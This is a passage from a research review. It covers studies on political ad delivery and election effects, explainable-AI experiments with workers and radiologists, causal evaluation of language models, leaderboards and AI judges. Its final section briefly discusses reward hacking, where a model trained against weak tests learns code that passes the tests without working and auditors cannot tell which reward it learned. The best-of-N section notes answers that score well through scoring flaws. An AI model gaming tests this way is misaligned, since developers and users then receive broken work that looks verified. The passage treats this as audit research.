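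Even these remainders are hard to interpret, because the party was one of the model's inputs and the model could already have learned most of any advantage a party had. The model explained only 40% of the variation between ads, which is good evidence that Meta's public data omit much of what determines delivery. The evidence for a bias towards populists is much weaker.

### Ads and votes in the 2021 German election

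An uneven audience matters more if ads change votes. In *The role of social media ads for election outcomes*, Bär, Pröllochs and Feuerriegel (2025) examined the same election using 21,641 ads for individual candidates, which received about 126 million impressions. Germans cast one vote for a local candidate and another for a party, and the team used the candidate vote. The data cover all 1,785 constituency candidates of the six main parties.

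The team modelled the logarithm of the ratio of each candidate's votes to abstentions in the constituency. The model controlled for the party vote in that constituency, the previous result, incumbency, the candidate's budget, team and time spent campaigning, and fixed differences between parties and between constituencies. An additional 200,000 impressions was associated with 2.1% more votes (interval 1.1% to 3.0%). For an average candidate, that is about 500 votes for €2,000, or €4 per vote. With 500 more votes, the runner-up would have won in 12 of the 299 constituencies, assuming that no rival gained votes by running more ads in response.

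These data are observational, and stronger candidates may advertise more. A candidate with an energetic local party may buy more ads and also knock on more doors. Parties may also spend more on candidates whose prospects are improving in ways the previous result doesn't capture. Controlling for fixed differences between constituencies doesn't remove this problem, because it arises from differences between candidates in the same constituency.

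Bär and colleagues respond with a sensitivity analysis, in which they calculate that even a hidden confounder three times as strong as incumbency or the measures of campaign effort would not explain away the result. But the model already includes the party vote and the previous result, which probably absorb much of what makes incumbents successful, so three times the remaining influence of incumbency may not be much. The margin of error may also be too narrow, because the team calculated it by treating each party as one cluster of related candidates, and six clusters are too few for that method to be reliable.

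Randomised evidence gives less support to the idea that social media ads are powerful. Researchers working with Meta during the 2020 US election removed political ads from the feeds of randomly chosen users for six weeks, in a sample of about 63,000 people on Facebook and Instagram. They detected no effect on turnout or on opinions of the candidates, according to a summary published by the Cato Institute. The German result could still hold, because the effects of each side's ads may cancel out when all of them are removed, whereas the German study estimates the effect of one candidate advertising more. But the experiment is a reason to treat €4 per vote as an association rather than the price of gaining a vote through advertising.

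### Delivery to men and women across Europe

Bär, Corso and colleagues (2026) studied ad delivery again, on a larger scale, in *Gender-based discrepancies in the algorithmic delivery of political ads on social media*. Their preprint covers more than 110,000 ads from 25 countries in the three months before the 2024 European Parliament election. They selected ads that did not target by gender and compared populist parties with others, adjusting for country, timing, platform, targeted age groups, images and the tone of the text.

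Their outcome is the male share of an ad's viewers minus the female share. In the main analysis, this gap was 6.2 percentage points higher for populist parties. It was 7.0 points higher for far-right parties than for centrist ones, and 7.4 points lower for far-left parties. The abstract describes the populist result as a male share 6 points higher, but a gap 6.2 points higher means a male share only 3.1 points higher, because the female share falls by the same amount. An appendix repeats the analysis with the male share itself as the outcome. Its figures for far-right and far-left parties are about half of those in the main analysis, as they should be, but its figure for populist parties is still 6.2, which is inconsistent.

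The main analysis gives an interval of 5.8 to 6.6 points for populist parties, but very similar models in the appendix have standard errors about ten times as large. With errors that large, the interval would run from about 2 to 10 points, so the direction of the difference looks fairly secure but its size does not.

The study does not establish whether the algorithm causes this. The team had no data on targeting by interest, occupation or location, which was common in Germany in 2021. A party that aimed its ads at people interested in hunting would reach a mostly male audience even if the algorithm had no effect. The team also classified each ad's text only as positive, neutral or negative, so the analysis cannot distinguish an ad about immigration from an equally negative one about childcare. When the team added information about images to a model that already included age targeting, the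 estimate fell from 8.5 to 6.2 points, and more detail about content might reduce it further. Bär and colleagues state that their data do not permit causal claims, but they also say that algorithmic delivery plays "a central role" in political exposure. The 2019 experiment is better evidence for that role than their own data.

### Two tests of remedies

The group's work on remedies benefits from random assignment. For the 2024 preprint *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech*, Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel ran a preregistered field experiment on replies that urge people to reconsider hateful posts. It included 2,664 users of X (formerly Twitter) who had posted such content. Some users received a standard reply, others received one that a language model had written for their post, and a control group received none. Each reply either appealed to empathy or warned of the consequences of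 such behaviour. The team recorded whether users deleted the post and whether their later language became less toxic.

The standard warning reduced hate speech, while the language model's replies did not and may have increased it. The experiment supports a causal claim about these messages on X, but the tailored replies differed from the standard ones in both authorship and content, so it cannot determine whether a human writing equally specific replies would have done better. The result does suggest that methods that succeed with paid survey participants may not work on hostile users who never asked for a conversation.

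In *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (CHI conference, 2026), Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel tested ways to teach people to recognise deepfakes, here realistic images made with AI. In an experiment with 1,200 Americans, they compared five kinds of training: written tips, visual examples of telltale signs, a game, practice with feedback, and an explanation of how AI generates the images. The training improved people's ability to tell deepfakes from real images by up to 13 percentage points without reducing their trust in the real ones. The result on trust matters because people who merely became more suspicious would also catch more fakes.

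Random assignment allows a causal claim about performance in the test. However, participants knew that some images were fake, and people scrolling through a feed usually have no such prompt. Telltale signs may disappear as image generators improve, so the written tips and visual examples could soon become outdated.

### For whom democracy interventions work

Both experiments mainly compare averages, which can hide differences in how people respond. In *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout*, Kim, Dahlke and colleagues (2026) argue that research on digital campaigns has neglected such differences and has often found no effect when looking only at the average. For example, in a 2023 field experiment by Aggarwal and colleagues with two million US voters, an advertising campaign against Donald Trump had no detectable effect on average turnout. But it raised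 turnout by an estimated 0.4 percentage points among voters leaning towards Joe Biden and lowered it by an estimated 0.3 points among those leaning towards Trump.

The group applied this idea to interventions meant to strengthen democracy in *Machine learning reveals heterogeneity in the effectiveness of democracy-strengthening interventions*, a preprint by Feuerriegel, Gerlach and colleagues that MCML lists for July 2026. They used machine learning to look for the people who respond most, and report that effectiveness varies. As in the radiotherapy study, some of the variation may be noise. Real differences between groups are also hard to detect. Even with two million voters, the difference between Biden and Trump supporters only narrowly passed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

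## Tests of AI assistance and of language models, 2024 to 2026

The group has also run randomised experiments on people who work with AI. Even if an AI system is usually right, its users still have to notice when it is wrong. The experiments test whether explaining each prediction helps them do so.

### Heatmaps in a factory and in radiology

Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, ran two preregistered experiments with professionals. Some participants saw only the AI's score for an image, from 0 to 100. Others also saw a heatmap highlighting the parts of the image that contributed to the score.

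At a Siemens factory in Switzerland, 48 workers inspected 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of them defective, with about ten seconds for each. The main outcome was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of defective boards a worker rejected and the share of faultless boards the worker approved. It was 88.6% for workers who saw only the score and 96.3% for those who also saw the heatmap, a gain of 7.7 points (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 12.0). Workers with heatmaps caught 93% of the defects, compared with 82% for those without, and were no slower.

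In the other experiment, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which had a lesion. Adding a heatmap to the score raised balanced accuracy from 79.1% to 83.8%, a gain of 4.7 points (interval 1.1 to 8.3). Both groups found 90.4% of the lesions, so the gain came from fewer false alarms. The averages imply that radiologists wrongly reported a lesion in about 32% of the healthy images with the score alone and 23% with the heatmap.

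Senoner and colleagues attribute the gains to experts following more of the correct predictions and overruling more of the wrong ones. Both happened in the factory, where workers with heatmaps overruled 96.9% of the wrong predictions, compared with 86.4% for workers without them. But radiologists with heatmaps overruled a smaller share of the wrong predictions than those without, 50.8% compared with 57.7%. Neither result is strong evidence about AI errors, because the accuracy figures for the two AI systems imply only five wrong predictions in each experiment.

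A heatmap also shows people where to look, which helps a worker with ten seconds per board whether or not it explains anything. When Senoner and colleagues repeated the factory task with untrained people recruited online, heatmaps raised their balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, almost as much as for the workers. This suggests that much of the benefit came from showing people where to look rather than from experts checking the AI's reasoning against their own knowledge. The experiments are therefore good evidence for heatmaps in visual inspection but weaker evidence for explanations in general.

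### Explanations from a language model

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested three explanation formats with 101 American radiologists. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases from a quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, using a short description and at least one scan. A control group worked without AI, and the others received advice from GPT-4.

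| Advice from GPT-4 | Radiologists | GPT-4's own accuracy | Gain over no AI, in points (95% interval) | Followed GPT-4 when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 24 | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25–31% |
| List of five diagnoses | 30 | 65% (first on list) | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 23 | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

Step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists most. Those who received it scored 7.2 points higher than those who saw only a diagnosis (interval 0.3 to 14.2). The lists did the most harm when GPT-4 was wrong, because radiologists then adopted its first diagnosis in most cases. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that doctors stop considering other possibilities because a list of five looks complete.

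They also argue that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors detect errors. The comparison with lists supports this, but the comparison with a diagnosis alone does not, since radiologists followed wrong advice about equally often in both groups. Another explanation is that the prompts changed GPT-4's answers as well as their format. GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases with step-by-step reasoning and in 15 when it gave only a diagnosis. That one extra correct case could account for up to 5 of the 7.2 points.

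Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage in a regression that adjusted for GPT-4's accuracy. But when Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, they found no significant effect. They argue that this removes the cases in which advice made the most difference. Whether the benefit comes from better answers or better explanations matters for any claim that explanations improve judgement, though a hospital choosing a prompt may not care. GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists, and today's best models are far more capable than GPT-4. Spitzer and colleagues think that lists may work better with more accurate models.

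### A warning about explanations

Feuerriegel also co-wrote *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025; journal version August 2026), a 17-author paper that urges caution and argues from examples rather than new data. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues point out that many explanations come from a separate algorithm applied to the AI system, so they can misdescribe how it works. Even accurate explanations can mislead, because a single decision often has several. A bank might tell a rejected applicant that a higher income would have changed the decision, but conceal that being male would also have changed it.

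They also warn that explanations can reveal personal data or trade secrets, and that a bank that tells customers why it flagged a payment may teach fraudsters what to avoid. People may also mistake an explanation of a prediction for an account of what causes the outcome. The reason a system refused someone credit may differ from the reason that person would fail to repay, so addressing the system's reason may not make repayment more likely.

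The warning is compatible with the experiments. Martens and colleagues accept that explanations can be vital and object only to assuming that they help. The lists in the radiology study are an example of the harm that Martens and colleagues describe. But Senoner and colleagues think similar gains are likely in other settings, whereas the warning implies that each new use needs its own test.

Evidence from outside the group supports testing each use of AI assistance. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, found that 76 of 87 studies comparing people with and without AI reported positive outcomes, but that explainability had both good and bad effects. In *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, Wright (2026) reports an experiment with 228 experienced evaluators of innovation proposals, which suggests that explanations can lead to worse decisions than recommendations alone.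 *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* proposes that an explanation should give its user information about whatever is uncertain in the decision. A heatmap that locates a possible defect does this, while a long list of factors in a credit score may not.

### Why the better model can look worse

In 2026 the group turned from people who use AI to the developers who build it. Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, a paper for the KDD data-mining conference, that many development decisions are causal questions, such as what would happen with different training data, another prompt or another model. The notation is the same as for patients, but X is now a user's query, A is the model that answers it, and Y is the value of the answer, perhaps minus its cost.

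The main example is a router, a program that assigns each query to a model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a router receives 1,000 hard and 1,000 easy queries and sends most of the hard ones to a larger model.

| Queries | Large model, correct | Small model, correct |
|---|---|---|
| Hard (1,000) | 540 of 900 (60%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| Easy (1,000) | 95 of 100 (95%) | 810 of 900 (90%) |
| All (2,000) | 635 of 1,000 (63.5%) | 850 of 1,000 (85%) |

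The large model is better at both kinds of query but looks 21.5 points worse overall because query difficulty is a confounder, as severity is in the hospital records. If each model had answered all 2,000 queries, the large one would have scored 77.5% and the small one 65%.

Unconfoundedness is easier to defend for a router than in medicine, because the router's developer can record everything that influenced its choice, which is rarely possible with a doctor. Overlap may be a bigger problem, since a router with a fixed rule might send every hard query to the large model. Frauen and colleagues leave open whether the prompt and the logged context are enough for a valid adjustment.

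Developers can also randomise, for example by sending a small share of queries to a randomly chosen model. This guarantees overlap and makes the propensity score known. Frauen and colleagues argue that experiments are often costly and that developers usually cannot retrain a model for every possible mixture of training data. Their argument is convincing for training data but less so for routing, where the main drawback of an experiment is that some users get a worse or more expensive answer.

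The KDD paper is a research agenda and contains no experiments. It cites results from other teams, including Tsiourvas, Sun and Perakis (2025), who found that correcting for non-random assignment can substantially improve routing. Frauen and colleagues consider it a strength to state assumptions that may fail, because developers can then see which conclusions their data do not support. They recommend sensitivity analysis and partial identification, but acknowledge that researchers have not yet worked out how to adapt sensitivity analysis to the evaluation of language models. They also caution that adding causal methods to training will not automatically make a model reason causally, which is more careful than CausalNet's announcement about ChatGPT.

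### Ranking models by human preferences

Public leaderboards such as LM Arena rank models using preference data. A user sees answers from two models and picks the better one. The usual way to turn these choices into a ranking is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model j a score r_j and assumes that

P(j preferred to k) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_j − r_k))

Two models with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. The formula also implies that if users prefer A to B and B to C, each with odds of 2 to 1, they prefer A to C with odds of 4 to 1.

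Real preferences need not follow this rule. Suppose a third of users rank three models A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Two-thirds of users then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle, because A's score would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's. If users see all pairs equally often, the fitted scores are equal and the formula wrongly predicts a 50% chance in every pairing. Otherwise, the ranking depends on which pairs the leaderboard shows most often. If users mostly see A against B, A comes first and B last, but if they mostly see B against C, B comes first and C last.

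In *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026) instead first choose what the score should mean and then define it directly from the preference probabilities. One option is the Borda score, a model's average chance of being preferred to each of the others. In the cycle it is 50% for all three models, however often each pair appears. This is accurate as an average but doesn't show the cycle. Another option, rank centrality, scores each model by the share of time a user would spend on it if they kept switching between models according to these preferences. Frauen and colleagues do not claim that any one score is best.

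To estimate a score, they train a machine-learning model to predict preferences for each prompt and pair, then correct the predictions using the choices people actually made. The correction divides each prediction error by the probability of having observed that pair, as in the doubly robust learner, and multiplies the result by how strongly that preference affects the score.

In simulations with 1,000 cases, the 95% intervals for Borda scores contained the true value in 17% of runs without the correction and 94% with it. On real data from Chatbot Arena, covering 32,980 prompts and 20 models, the correction changed the scores fairly little. Its practical benefit so far is a more believable margin of error, because the uncorrected intervals had almost no width, which would make small differences between models look certain.

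According to the same theory, the comparisons worth paying people to judge are cheap ones on which people disagree and which strongly affect the scores. In simulations, choosing pairs this way reduced the error by roughly 4% to 15% compared with choosing them at random, but the confidence intervals overlapped. The method assumes that the recorded prompts explain which preferences are missing. If users vote mostly when an answer annoys them, neither the correction nor showing them randomly chosen models can remove the resulting bias.

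### Correcting an AI judge

Human judgements are expensive, so developers often have another language model grade the answers. These models can favour long answers or their own answers. Frauen and colleagues note in the KDD paper that grading more answers does not remove this bias.

A small sample of human ratings can correct an AI judge's average score. Suppose the judge gives 10,000 answers a mean score of 0.70. People rate 200 of these answers, chosen at random, and give them a mean of 0.60, while the judge's mean for the same 200 is 0.72. The judge's scores are therefore 0.12 too high on average, and the corrected mean is 0.70 − 0.12 = 0.58.

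The result is lower than the human average of 0.60 because the judge rated the 200 answers slightly above the full set, which suggests that the sample was a little better than usual. This adjustment can improve the estimate if the judge follows human opinion closely. If human scores have a standard deviation of 0.4, the standard error of their average is about 0.028. If the differences between judge and human scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error of the corrected score is about half that. If the judge follows human opinion poorly, the corrected score could be less precise than the human average alone. The 200 answers must also represent the rest. If people check only short answers and the judge favours long ones, the correction will be too small. The KDD paper leaves open how large the gains are in practice.

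### Choosing the best of several answers

Developers also use automatic scores to improve answers. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes N answers to a prompt and a scoring program selects the one with the highest score. A larger N gives more chances of a good answer, but also of one that scores well because of a flaw in the scoring. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows this on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. For three language models, the score of the selected answer kept rising with N, while the share of correct answers peaked and then fell.

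In their October preprint, Schweisthal and colleagues estimate how well each N would work from logs that contain one answer and one outcome per prompt. The usual methods need the probability that the model would write each answer, which companies that sell access to a model often do not reveal. Their method uses ranks instead. If an answer scores higher than a share F of the model's other answers, and no two answers tie, best-of-N is N × F^(N−1) times as likely to return it as ordinary sampling. With N = 4, an answer that beats 90% of the others gets a weight of 4 × 0.9³ ≈ 2.9, and one that beats half of them gets 4 × 0.5³ = 0.5. A developer can estimate F by asking the model for more answers and scoring them. The weights are then used in a doubly robust estimator.

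Large values of N remain difficult because the estimate then depends on a few logged answers near the very top. With N = 64, even the answer that beats 90% of the others has a weight below 0.1. Schweisthal and colleagues therefore offer a cautious rule that chooses the N with the highest lower confidence bound on its improvement over a single answer, and keeps N = 1 if no bound is above zero. They report accurate estimates and effective choices of N in simulations and on GSM8K. However, developers can check GSM8K's mathematics answers automatically, so the method would be more useful where each outcome requires a real user. Choosing N well may also not be enough. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them? (2025)*, by another team, shows that best-of-N can be worse than other ways of using the same samples.

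### Safety audits and research reporting

Identifiability also limits what a safety audit can establish. Suppose developers train a model to write code, with tests that catch every bug. A reward for working code and a reward for passing the tests would then produce the same behaviour. With weaker tests, the reward for passing would favour code that passes the tests but doesn't work. An auditor who had seen only the original tasks could not tell which reward described the model, however many outputs they checked.

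Frauen and colleagues propose that auditors report all the reward functions compatible with a model's behaviour, and use them to bound the probability of harmful actions in new conditions. They cite Bou and colleagues (2026), who estimate a probability distribution over such functions. Reporting all of them would prevent an auditor from approving a model because one harmless reward fits its behaviour, but the resulting bounds could be too wide to support a decision. Auditors could narrow them by creating conditions in which the candidate rewards predict different behaviour, for example by giving the model deliberately faulty tests.

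*A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* (Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues, 2026) presents GUIDE-LLM, a checklist by 81 authors for researchers who use language models to label data or simulate human participants. It asks them to report how they used a model, why they chose that method and what they did to ensure responsible research. These details make a study easier to check, but they do not make the model's labels or simulated answers accurate.
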